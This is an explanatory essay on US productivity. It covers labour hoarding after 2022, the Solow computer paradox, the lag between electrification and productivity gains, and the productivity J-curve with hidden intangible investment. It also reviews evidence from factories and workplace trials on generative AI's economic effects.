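The explanation with the best direct evidence is that firms have shed surplus workers. Suppose a company needs only 95 workers during a slump but keeps 100 because it expects business to recover and hiring is expensive. Economists call this labour hoarding. When five workers later leave and the company doesn't replace them, output per worker rises by just over 5%. TFP rises too, because BLS had been counting the idle hours as an input. This gain doesn't come from a better way of working, and the company can get it only once.

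Luck argues that US productivity growth rose after 2022 because growth in labour input slowed. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output grew at much the same pace. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%. He compares the recent period with the recovery from the 2009 recession, when productivity rose because labour fell faster than output.

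That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because AI that replaces staff would also let firms produce the same output with fewer hours. Luck also describes hours as falling, but BLS's figures show them nearly flat in 2024 and 2025. His comparison of industries is more convincing. Growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. When he included both surplus workers and AI exposure in one statistical model, surplus workers still predicted the slowdown, and none of the AI measures did.

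A shortage of new workers could have had a similar effect. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that job creation and labour force growth were near zero in 2025. When hours grow more slowly, capital per hour rises faster. If capital earns 40% of income and firms keep investing at the same rate, a slowdown of 1.3 percentage points in hours growth adds about 0.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth. In practice the effect was smaller because, as Luck finds, capital growth also slowed. Slower workforce growth also can't explain why TFP has grown faster since 2019.

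AI's measured effect on jobs is far too small to explain the weak hiring. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in October 2026 that employment in the industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 jobs below trend over three months, compared with about 135 million employees in the private sector. Hiring for AI-related construction roughly offset that shortfall.

The pandemic also led many people to change jobs in 2021 and 2022, and Americans have applied to start far more businesses since 2020 than before. If workers moved from less productive firms to more productive ones, output per hour would rise even without new technology. The gains in retail are consistent with this, since many of the new businesses sell online. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because many applications never lead to a firm with employees.

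If labour hoarding or the business cycle explains the faster growth, it should fade. If most of the surplus workers had gone by 2025, productivity growth should have slowed by now. It has slowed since 2024, but only to about its long-run average. If firms' use of AI is starting to take over as the source of growth, the gains should spread beyond data centres and software publishers to industries that only buy AI. Finance is a good place to look for this, because banks and insurers use AI heavily but sell very little of it.

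## How long did computers take to show up in productivity?

American firms began buying commercial computers in the 1950s and personal computers in the early 1980s, but growth in output per hour did not speed up until about 1995, and it slowed again after 2004. Economists spent much of the time before the speedup arguing about the missing gains, as they now do about AI. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had already called AI's absence from the figures a "redux" of the earlier puzzle before ChatGPT was released.

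In 1987 Robert Solow, who had worked out growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reported that labour productivity had grown by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1% a year since, while annual TFP growth had fallen from 1.9% to 0.2%.

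The remark combined two problems, that computers seemed to add little and that the whole economy had slowed. Productivity growth fell in most rich countries after 1973, when few firms owned many computers, so computers can't have been the main cause. The Harvard economist Zvi Griliches argued that the slowdown was a real puzzle, but not one about computers. The question about computers was why they had not offset it.

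### Where economists looked for the missing gains

In a 1993 review, Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four groups. Statisticians might be measuring output badly, firms might need time to learn, some firms might be gaining at the expense of others, or managers might be wasting money. Triplett later tested a list of seven. The explanation that has held up best is that firms owned too few computers for the effect to be large, which is on Triplett's list but outside Brynjolfsson's four groups.

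Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, used growth accounting to measure how much computers added to output growth. Computing equipment earned only about 0.9% of national income in 1993, and an input that small adds little to growth even when it grows very fast. They estimated that computers contributed 0.21 percentage points a year to output growth of 2.27% in 1980–92. Including software and the people who worked with it, the contribution was 0.40 points in 1987–93. Even if computers earned far higher returns than other equipment, as some economists believed, hardware would have contributed only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

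Computers looked more important than this because firms spent so much on them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* put their share of American equipment investment in 1996 at more than 27%. But that figure uses inflation-adjusted dollars, which exaggerate the share. Triplett puts it at about 14% in 1997 in current dollars. Much of that spending also went on replacing outdated machines. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 cents a year per dollar of its value: 4 cents of profit, 30 cents for depreciation and 34 cents for the fall in computer prices.

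Triplett points out that a small share explains why computers, as an input, added little to output, but not why TFP was growing so slowly.

Griliches thought the gains existed but the statistics missed them. More than 70% of private computer investment went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. For example, a cash machine withdrawal cost a bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, so banks saved almost nothing. Customers gained convenience, which banks didn't charge for and GDP didn't include.

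Triplett agreed that measurement errors probably made productivity growth look too low, but doubted that they were big enough to explain the slowdown. Bad measurement can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse. Services did grow as a share of the economy, but too little and too gradually to account for an abrupt drop in productivity growth. Better measures don't always show faster growth, either. When researchers measured banks' output in ways that Triplett found more sensible, TFP in banking was falling. TFP growth also fell as computer use rose in some factories whose output is comparatively easy to count, such as those making stone, clay and glass products.

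Computers can also help one firm by taking business from another. If an airline uses a better booking system to win passengers from a rival, its output per worker rises and the rival's falls, but the industry carries the same number of people. Triplett cites stock market research that concluded better information mainly changed who made the profits. If computers only shifted business between firms, they would raise the productivity of the firms that bought them but not of their industries. Economists could test this once they had better industry data.

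There was plenty of evidence that companies wasted money on computers, though much of it was anecdotal. In 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies had abandoned 42% of their information-technology projects. Triplett noticed that this evidence supports opposite forecasts. If firms were misusing good machines, they would learn, and the gains would come later. If the machines were less useful than buyers had expected, firms had already bought too many.

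Triplett's last explanation was that there was no paradox, because people were counting new products when they should have been looking at percentage growth. The average American grocery shop stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Shops added more products in the second period, but the range quadrupled in the first and only doubled in the second. Productivity growth speeds up only if the percentage rate of improvement rises, so a steady stream of impressive inventions is compatible with flat or falling productivity growth.

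### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for patience about computers and productivity in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Inventors had produced a practical light bulb by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, reports that in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not supply more than half of factory power until the early 1920s, four decades after the first power station opened. Manufacturing productivity growth took off at the same time.

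The delay in electricity's productivity gains had a lot to do with factory buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove shafts and belts throughout the plant. As History News Network describes, this meant stacking the floors around the engine and running every belt at the same speed. The first factories to switch to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the belts, which saved some energy. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because the machines could then be arranged in the order of the work, in a single-storey building, and one could stop without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to knock down a factory that still worked. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

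Triplett didn't think computers would follow the same path as electricity, because their prices had behaved so differently. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years. Electricity only began to get cheaper in its fourth decade, so water-powered mills kept running long after it arrived, and factories first used it for things that water and steam couldn't do. Computers quickly replaced the mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters they competed with. He argued that firms had computerised their most valuable tasks first, so each further fall in price led them to computerise less valuable ones, and the best gains were already in the past.

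David was right that a rise would come, but it's hard to know how much credit his analogy with electricity deserves. Technologies that take decades to raise productivity look the same early on as those that never do, and historians write more about the first kind. Electricity shows that a forty-year delay is possible, but not whether any particular new technology is in the middle of one.

### The acceleration after 1995

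Early statistics and forecasts missed the rise. In February 1997 BLS reported that productivity had grown by 0.8% in 1996. A year later it had raised the figure to 1.9%, and by 2007 it was 2.7%. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) attributes the first big revision to higher output and to a new survey that took 0.6 percentage points off growth in hours. In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year over the next decade. Four years later it expected 2.7%. Triplett's paper on the missing gains is dated May 1998, when the acceleration was already in its third year.

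Information technology (IT) here means computers, software and communication equipment. Economists measured the gains from using IT, which count as capital deepening, separately from TFP growth among the firms that made it. Bontadini and colleagues later did the same for software.

Oliner and Sichel estimated the makers' TFP growth from prices. If the price of chips collapses while chip makers' wages and materials cost about the same, and the companies stay in business, they must be producing much more from each unit of input. The economists put TFP growth at 45% a year in chip making and 16.3% in computer making for 1996–99. To get the national figure, they weighted each industry by its sales as a share of nonfarm business output:

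TFP growth = (0.9% × 45.0) + (1.3% × 16.3) + (98.7% × 0.63) ≈ 1.25% a year

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the value of chips is also counted in the value of the computers that contain them. Chips and computers together were about 2% of output but accounted for half of all TFP growth. The method's weakness is that prices can also fall because demand is weak. Oliner and Sichel found that profit margins at Intel, the largest chip maker, had risen, which suggests that costs really were falling.

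Jorgenson and Stiroh, working separately in 2000, attributed about 55% of labour productivity growth in 1995–98 to IT, of which 0.7 points came from using it and 0.64 from making it. These are shares of total growth. To explain the acceleration, economists have to compare the boom years with an earlier period. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, did this for the whole boom, up to 2004. In percentage points a year, three such comparisons look like this:

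| | Periods compared | Rise in labour productivity growth | From using IT | From making IT | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 and 1996–99 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Byrne and colleagues | 1974–95 and 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

In the late 1990s, IT accounted for nearly 80% of the acceleration in productivity growth. Oliner and Sichel's own figure is two-thirds, because they count only the chips that go into computers. Over the whole period to 2004, IT accounted for only about half. Its share fell because productivity grew even faster after 2000, while firms almost stopped increasing their IT spending after the dot-com boom collapsed.

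Jorgenson and colleagues found that growth in real IT investment dropped from 22.2% a year in 1995–2000 to 1.7% in 2000–05, yet labour productivity growth rose from 2.7% to 3.1%. Part of the reason was that hours worked fell by 0.16% a year, which raised capital per hour even though business investment wasn't growing. The larger part was TFP growth outside the IT industries, which rose from 0.42 to 0.77 points. That rise may have been the usual rebound after a recession, or the result of firms learning to use the IT they had bought in the 1990s. The economists Susanto Basu and John Fernald found some support for the second explanation, because TFP growth in an industry was related to how much IT it had bought in earlier years.

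### Did the firms that used computers gain?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the most prominent sceptic. In 1999 he argued that more efficient computer making explained the whole rise in the underlying productivity trend, and that the business cycle explained the rest of the speed-up. Revised data soon left about 0.2 points of the trend increase that computer making didn't explain. In 2000 he widened his argument, finding that the underlying improvement was confined to companies making durable goods, including computers. In the other 88% of the private economy, trend TFP growth had slowed, even though these industries had bought most of the computers.

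Gordon's objection matters because, if only the makers of IT had become more productive, the rest of the economy would have got cheaper computers but no new way of working. Oliner and Sichel replied that his result depended on separating the trend from the cycle in the middle of a boom, which is very difficult. Capital deepening also raised users' output per hour, even if their TFP didn't change. Jorgenson and colleagues add that standard theory predicts this, because firms buy more computers when they get cheaper and earn an ordinary return on them.

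Better industry data provided more evidence against Gordon's view. In 2002 Stiroh compared 61 industries and found that those that had invested most heavily in IT before productivity growth accelerated had much larger productivity gains afterwards. Industries that made IT or used a lot of it accounted for nearly all of the national acceleration, and the others contributed nothing on net. Triplett himself, with Barry Bosworth, found that productivity growth had also picked up in services, mostly because of faster TFP growth. These results weaken the idea that computers mainly moved business from one firm to another, because whole industries were producing more per hour.

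Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared growth in individual companies' stocks of computers with growth in their productivity, over one year and over longer periods. An early version of their work, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used data on 600 large American firms for 1987–94, when national figures showed little gain from computers. In the version published in 2003, which covered 527 firms, computers earned roughly a normal return over one year, but their contribution over five to seven years was up to five times as large.

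Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that computers were only part of what firms were paying for. Firms also had to retrain staff, change who made decisions and redesign their work, which took years and mostly didn't count as investment. This is the idea behind the productivity J-curve. Some of the apparent growth in returns may instead reflect better measurement, because yearly figures on a firm's computers contain many errors, which hide a real relationship but matter less over longer periods. The sample also leaves out small firms, which had less money to spend on reorganising.

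### The slowdown after 2004

The acceleration ended almost as suddenly as it had begun. Byrne and colleagues divide labour productivity growth into these parts, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Worker composition | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
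| TFP outside the IT industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Utilisation and the cost of installing equipment | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Productivity growth returned to the same rate as in the slow decades. About half of the drop came from IT, whose contribution fell below its level before 1995. Computer makers were improving more slowly, and much of the manufacturing had moved abroad. By 2012, the share of nonfarm business output from computers, communication equipment and chips had fallen more than 70% from its peak in 2000. The other half of the drop came from TFP in the rest of the economy, which nearly stopped growing. The financial crisis of 2008 may have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it, and economists still disagree about whether some of the slowdown is a measurement error.

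Few people had expected the slowdown. In 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues saw little evidence that the resurgence was over and projected productivity growth of about 2.5% a year for the next decade, with a pessimistic case of 1.4%. The outcome was close to the pessimistic case. In 2013 Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that almost all analysts had missed the big turns in productivity growth. They projected 1.8% a year, or 2.5% if faster progress in computing spread to other industries. BLS's average for the whole 2007–19 cycle was 1.5%.

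The slowdown prompted a new look at the industries that use computers. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors published "Return of the Solow Paradox?", which tested whether productivity grew faster in the American factories that invested most in IT. They left out computer makers, whose enormous measured gains can dominate an average. They found some evidence of faster growth, depending on how they measured IT use, but none after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because jobs fell even faster than output, which shrank relative to the rest of manufacturing.

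This result is a serious problem for the view that computers were transforming the companies that bought them, since a factory with a much better production method would normally cut its prices and sell more. But most computers went to services, where Stiroh, and Triplett and Bosworth, found gains. Both findings can be true if computers did more for shops and wholesalers than for factories.

In *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on work by Byrne and colleagues, Chad Syverson found a more hopeful precedent in the spread of electricity. Productivity growth had also slowed at a roughly similar stage of electrification, then sped up again. His comparison left open the possibility of a second computer boom, though one that would have taken much longer to arrive than the decade or so many people had in mind in 2013.

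### The length of the lag, and what could change it for AI

Computers were slow to show up in productivity partly because firms had to accumulate enough of them to matter. Hardware's share of income was only about 1% in 1974–90. By 1996–99 it was 1.8%, and the stock was growing by 36% a year, which added about 0.6 points to output growth. This part of the delay should be shorter for AI. The worldwide spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 equal about 2% of US GDP. If AI servers earn an ordinary return in the United States, it shouldn't take decades for them to show up in capital deepening.

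Reorganisation is harder to speed up. The firms Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied needed five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers, and factories needed much longer to rebuild around electric motors. Four years after ChatGPT's release, a firm that adopted AI in 2023 would still be in the middle of those five to seven years. The weak evidence of gains among AI's users is therefore consistent with either slow success or disappointing results, and we can't tell which from the history of computers.

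Nine years of growth at an extra 1.5 points left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. That gain lasted after growth slowed again. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of one-off gain to the light bulb, which stopped adding to productivity growth once every workplace had one. They expect generative AI to be more like the dynamo, which kept producing further inventions. But computers also kept improving and led to further inventions, including the internet, and productivity growth still fell back.

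The United States may also get less productivity growth from making AI equipment than it got from making computers. In the late 1990s, improvements in chip making raised American TFP directly because much of the production was in the country. Most leading AI chips are now made in Taiwan, and US GDP largely misses the value of their American design. During the computer boom, productivity growth outside the IT industries became strong only after 2000, when IT investment had stalled. If AI follows that pattern, the gains from using it could arrive after the spending has peaked.

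## What is the productivity J-curve, and does it fit AI?

The productivity J-curve is the hypothesis that official statistics understate the effect of a major new technology while firms are learning to use it, and overstate it later. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed it in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) for general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as electricity and computers did. If it fits AI, weak productivity figures today could be leaving out investment that will raise output later.

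The evidence supports only part of the J-curve explanation. American factories that adopted AI were less productive at first, and those that survived then grew faster. But economists who studied these factories attribute the initial drop more to real disruption than to errors in the statistics. Direct estimates of hidden investment imply that the errors are small, though these estimates run only to 2017.

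### Investment that the accounts leave out

The retraining and reorganisation that firms needed to benefit from computers are examples of intangible capital, or lasting assets without physical form. National accounts record some of it, such as software and research. Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, list the kinds the accounts leave out: design, staff training, market research, branding and the redesign of business processes. If a firm hires a consultant to redesign its processes, the accounts treat the fee as an intermediate input rather than investment. If its own employees do the job, the accounts include their hours but not what they built.

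In the model, a firm that adopts the technology moves some workers and money from making things for sale to building intangible capital. Recorded inputs stay the same while recorded output falls, so measured TFP is too low. Once the new processes work, those workers return to ordinary production, and the intangible capital helps everyone produce more. Recorded output rises with no recorded increase in inputs, so measured TFP growth is too high. On a chart, the error in measured TFP dips below zero and then climbs well above it, in a rough J shape.

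In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. Four of them spend two years redesigning processes, while the other 96 make 96 units a year. If a worker's time is worth one unit a year, the four have built 8 units of intangible capital. In the third year they return to production, and the new processes add 2 units, so output is 102.

| | Before | First year of redesign | Second year of redesign | Third year |
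|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 96 | 102 |
| Hidden investment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Full output | 100 | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Growth in measured output | | −4% | 0% | 6.25% |
| Growth in full output | | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Hours worked never change, so official growth accounting would record the whole 6.25% as TFP growth. Fully counted output grew by only 2%, all of it a return on the new capital (2 units a year on an investment of 8), so true TFP didn't change. Most of the measured jump came from four people returning to work that the official accounts include.

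Measured growth in the second year is zero, which is correct, even though four people are still redesigning. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. If it stays constant, measured output is too low but its growth rate is right.

### The adjusted growth equation

Corrado and colleagues show that the equation Brynjolfsson and his co-authors derive can be written as

g* = (1 − ω)g + ωn − σr

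Here g is measured TFP growth, g* is true TFP growth, n is the growth rate of hidden investment, and r is the growth rate of the intangible capital stock. Full output is measured output plus hidden investment. Hidden investment makes up a share ω of full output, and the intangible capital stock earns a share σ of it.

The term ωn adds the output that the accounts missed, and σr subtracts the growth that came from an input they missed. Measured TFP growth is multiplied by (1 − ω) because measured output is only part of full output. In the third year of the example, measured TFP grows by 6.25% and ω is 4%, so the first term is 6 points. Hidden investment drops from 4 units to zero, so ωn is −4 points. The new capital goes from earning nothing to earning 2 units, so σr is 2 points. True TFP growth is therefore 6 − 4 − 2, or zero.

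The equation also implies that hiding half a percentage point of AI-driven TFP growth in one year would require hidden investment to rise by about half a per cent of output, or roughly $160 billion in the United States. Hiding the same amount the next year would require a further rise of $160 billion. After three years, firms would be spending almost $500 billion a year more on reorganisation than at the start, which is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on buildings and equipment worldwide in 2025. The true requirement would be higher, because returns on the early investment would already be raising measured growth.

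That is equivalent to each American worker spending about one extra hour a week on learning and reorganising. This could conceivably happen, but the national accounts have no line that would show whether it has.

### Inferring hidden investment from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from what investors will pay for companies. Suppose two companies each own $100 million of buildings and machines. One of them also owns $10 million of software, and the stock market values it at $60 million more than the other. The software accounts for $10 million of the difference, and they attribute the other $50 million to intangible capital that goes with the software, such as trained staff and better processes.

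A regression across many listed companies does the same thing on a larger scale, estimating how much extra market value goes with each dollar of a recorded asset. If each dollar of software comes with $5 of hidden capital, then when firms invest $100 billion in software in a year, they also make $500 billion of hidden investment. Adding up the yearly amounts and subtracting depreciation gives the hidden stock. The economists can then put the hidden investment and the hidden stock into the equation.

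They applied the method to research and development, software, and computer hardware. The error for research was small because firms had invested in it steadily for decades, so the uncounted investment and uncounted returns roughly offset each other. Software, which was still in the understated phase, had the largest effect, and hardware had a smaller one. By the end of 2017, correcting for the hidden capital that goes with hardware and software made the level of TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure.

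That gap is in the level of TFP, and it built up over decades. An earlier version of the paper put it at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so over the next 13 years the correction added about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. This is small compared with the 1.5-point fall in labour productivity growth after 2004. The correction also raises growth before 2004, so it does little to explain the slowdown. In the same version, the separately estimated effect of AI on measured productivity was small but growing.

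The main objection to this method is that share prices reflect other things besides useful capital. A company may be worth more than its recorded assets because it has little competition and can charge high prices. Investors may also be too optimistic. If half of the $50 million in the example comes from monopoly profit, the method's estimate of hidden capital is twice the true amount. If share prices then fell by half, hidden capital would seem to disappear even though the company's know-how had not changed.

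Comparing companies in the same year removes some of the effect of a general stock-market boom, but not of a boom concentrated in the companies that own the most software, as in the late 1990s. Monopoly profit is harder to separate, because good software and well-organised staff are often the reason a company has few competitors. The problem is worse for AI, because much of the rise in share prices since 2022 has gone to companies that sell AI or computing. Their value is weak evidence of whether banks and hospitals have reorganised their work around AI.

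### Adding up the spending directly

Without using share prices, Corrado and colleagues estimated what firms in the United States and ten European countries spent on each kind of intangible asset from 1995 to 2017, including the kinds that national accounts ignore. They then compared TFP growth with and without this spending.

They found a lot of uncounted investment but "little sign of a 'J-curve' effect". In Europe, the error in measured TFP growth was at most about 0.2 percentage points a year and showed no particular trend. The United States showed a hint of a J-curve. Measured TFP growth there went from almost 0.4 points a year too high to about 0.2 points too low in 2011, and the error then moved back towards positive. Measurement error may therefore explain part of the American slowdown before the financial crisis, but not a large part.

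Both methods put the error in the United States around 2011 at a few tenths of a point, but they give different answers about how long it lasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that official figures were still falling further behind in 2017. In Corrado and colleagues' estimates, the payoff starts soon after the investment because they assume that most intangible capital loses its value fast: 31.5% a year for software, 40% for training and organisational capital, and 55% for brands, though only 15% for research.

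An asset that loses value fast has to earn a lot while it lasts. In the invented economy, the 8 units of new capital yielded 2 units a year, or 25%, which is about right for an asset that loses 15% of its value a year if investors also expect a 10% return. If the capital lost 40% a year, it would have to yield 50%, or 4 units, in its first year. Measured output would jump to 104, then drop to 102.4 a year later as the capital wore out. The dip would be shorter, and the rise after it sharper and briefer.

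Depreciation may therefore be the most important unknown about a J-curve for AI. If firms have to redesign their work every time a much better model comes out, the hidden capital won't last and the J will be over within a few years. If a redesign for one model also works for the next, the J could be deep and long. Corrado and colleagues say that AI investment may depreciate much more slowly than the rates they used, and that 2017 may have been too early to see any effect. They also say that work firms do in-house is extremely hard to detect. Their method could easily miss the time employees spend working out how to use a chatbot.

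However, national accounts already record more of AI than they did of earlier technologies, because they now count software and research as investment. The investment they still leave out is mostly training and reorganisation by the firms that use AI.

### Factories that adopted AI

The best test at the level of individual businesses comes from American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factory managers. The questions covered uses such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and technologies such as machine vision. The answers refer to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study is about AI that predicts and recognises things, not AI that writes. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), their companion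 paper based on about 28,500 factories, reports that only 22.8% of them used any AI.

They combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated how TFP changes when a factory's index is one standard deviation higher, which is a moderately large difference. They did this in three ways:

| Comparison | Data | Difference in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Factories with similar size, equipment, software and management | 2021 survey | 1.33% lower |
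| The same firms before and after adopting AI | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Factories that adopted only because they had the expertise | 2021 survey | 44% lower |

Factories that used more AI looked more productive until the economists adjusted for size, management and capital, after which the association turned negative. Large, well-run factories are more likely to adopt AI, so this bias probably makes the losses in the first two rows look smaller than they are.

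The 44% figure comes from a different comparison, between factories whose managers said a lack of expertise stopped them from using AI (about 12%) and factories without that problem. The second group used about 8% more AI. The economists assume that AI expertise affects output only through the use of AI, so they attribute the difference in productivity to the extra use. The estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of factories that would not have adopted AI if they had lacked expertise. Many of these had not digitised much of their information, so it is plausible that they struggled. But a 44% loss is worth about as much as the average factory's annual profit, and the estimate depends on an assumption that no one can fully test. Even a small direct link between expertise and productivity could distort it a lot. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described its findings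 as causal evidence, but the December 2025 version says that the method is not meant to give definitive causal estimates, which seems right.

The evidence for the later rise comes from following firms over time. Firms that already used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had faster growth in sales, employment and output per hour than other firms. Among younger factories, output per hour grew about 2% more over the four years for each standard deviation of AI use. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the dip. It leaves out adopters that closed, and if those were the worst-hit firms, the survivors look better than the average adopter. The economists also don't know what year each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts or whether the later gains make up for it.

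Factories that used more AI had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut staff, which helps explain why their productivity fell. In factories at least 25 years old, managers also dropped practices that had worked well, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. This explains about half of the productivity loss at those factories. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran told MIT Sloan, adding that the changes it requires cause friction, especially in established firms.

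These findings support a J-curve in performance, but not necessarily the J-curve in measurement that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed. In their model, the factory produces as much as before, but statisticians miss the part of its output that consists of new processes. In the Census data, much of the missing output seems never to have been produced. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". If they are right, the low official figures during the dip are mostly correct. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a factory can learn something from a botched installation, and the accounts don't record that learning. But they also don't record the intangible capital that an old factory destroys when it abandons a good way of working.

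The dip in manufacturing is also too small to change national figures much. Manufacturing produces about a tenth of American GDP. If the factories that used AI in 2021 produced a quarter of the sector's output, and all of them lost 2% of their own output, GDP would have been about 0.05% lower. For a J-curve to hide a large national gain, it would also have to occur in offices, shops and hospitals.

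### Where is the dip?

If generative AI is a general-purpose technology at an early stage, the J-curve model predicts that measured productivity growth should now understate actual growth. Yet US labour productivity and TFP have both grown faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle. The national figures alone do not suggest that firms are diverting a growing share of their effort into unmeasured investment.

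One possible reply is that the dip is relative to a path we can't observe, so growth of 2.1% over the latest year might have been 2.6% without the hidden investment. This could be true only if firms are increasing that investment by something like $160 billion a year. The other is that the dip came earlier and the investment is now raising measured output, which Brynjolfsson calls the "harvest phase".

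In the model, measured TFP growth during the harvest is too high because the official figures treat returns on old investment as new efficiency. If Brynjolfsson is right about the timing, the recent figures exaggerate how fast the underlying technology is improving, and part of the growth will fade when the hidden stock stops growing. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses introduce AI. This commercial interest is no reason to dismiss his argument, but his estimates need checking by people without such a stake.

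### What would count against the hypothesis

People can use the J-curve to excuse any absence of gains. They can attribute weak productivity to ongoing investment, and strong productivity to that investment paying off. In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a consultant's method for scoring companies, Dean Barr gives what he calls the definitive answer on where the return on AI investment is: "it is there, but delayed". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve because firms have the tools but not yet the habits of specifying and checking what the tools produce. That may describe many software teams well, but no one can know that productivity has reached the bottom until it recovers.

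The J-curve model is easier to test than vague versions of the idea, because the gap between true and measured TFP growth depends on particular quantities that researchers can look for. If surveys found that firms using AI spent little extra time and money on training and reorganisation, hidden investment wouldn't explain weak productivity growth. Nor would it if that spending had stopped growing, because steady investment doesn't lower measured growth.

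Forecasters can also commit to dates. Barr expects costs to come in the first 12 to 18 months and most of the benefit to arrive within 24 to 42 months, although he also says that the lag for major technologies can last 20 or 30 years. The first claim can be tested now, because firms that adopted generative AI at the start of 2023 passed the 42-month mark in the middle of 2026. The second can't be proved wrong before the 2040s, so it is of little use to anyone making decisions today. A reasonable compromise is the five to seven years that large firms needed to get the full benefit of their computers. On that timeline, firms that adopted generative AI in 2023 should be clearly more productive by about 2030 than similar firms that didn't. The comparison has to include the adopters that failed.

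The gains should also be larger where firms reorganised more. This is the most useful test because it separates the J-curve from the simpler idea that good technology takes time to spread. If firms that redesigned their work around AI do no better than firms that only bought subscriptions, the hidden capital is not worth much, whatever investors pay for it. The J-curve would also be wrong for AI if firms got large gains at once without reorganising. That would be good for the economy, but there would be no delayed benefits still to come from investment made in the weak years.

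## Why have gains on single tasks not added up to a national gain?

Generative AI often cuts the time a suitable task takes by 10% to 25%, but people spend only a small share of their working hours on such tasks. Multiplying the saving by that share gives an expected gain in national productivity of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. A gain that small is hard to detect because statisticians often revise the productivity figures by more than that. Some of the time workers save also never becomes extra output.

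### Trials of AI at work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents who had it solved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained most, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined randomised trials of an AI coding assistant among 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

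Newer trials have given more mixed results. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings to a random subset of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent two fewer hours on email each week, but the study detected no change in the amount or mix of work they did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

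METR's February 2026 follow-up points to an improvement. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no change. Many programmers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most.

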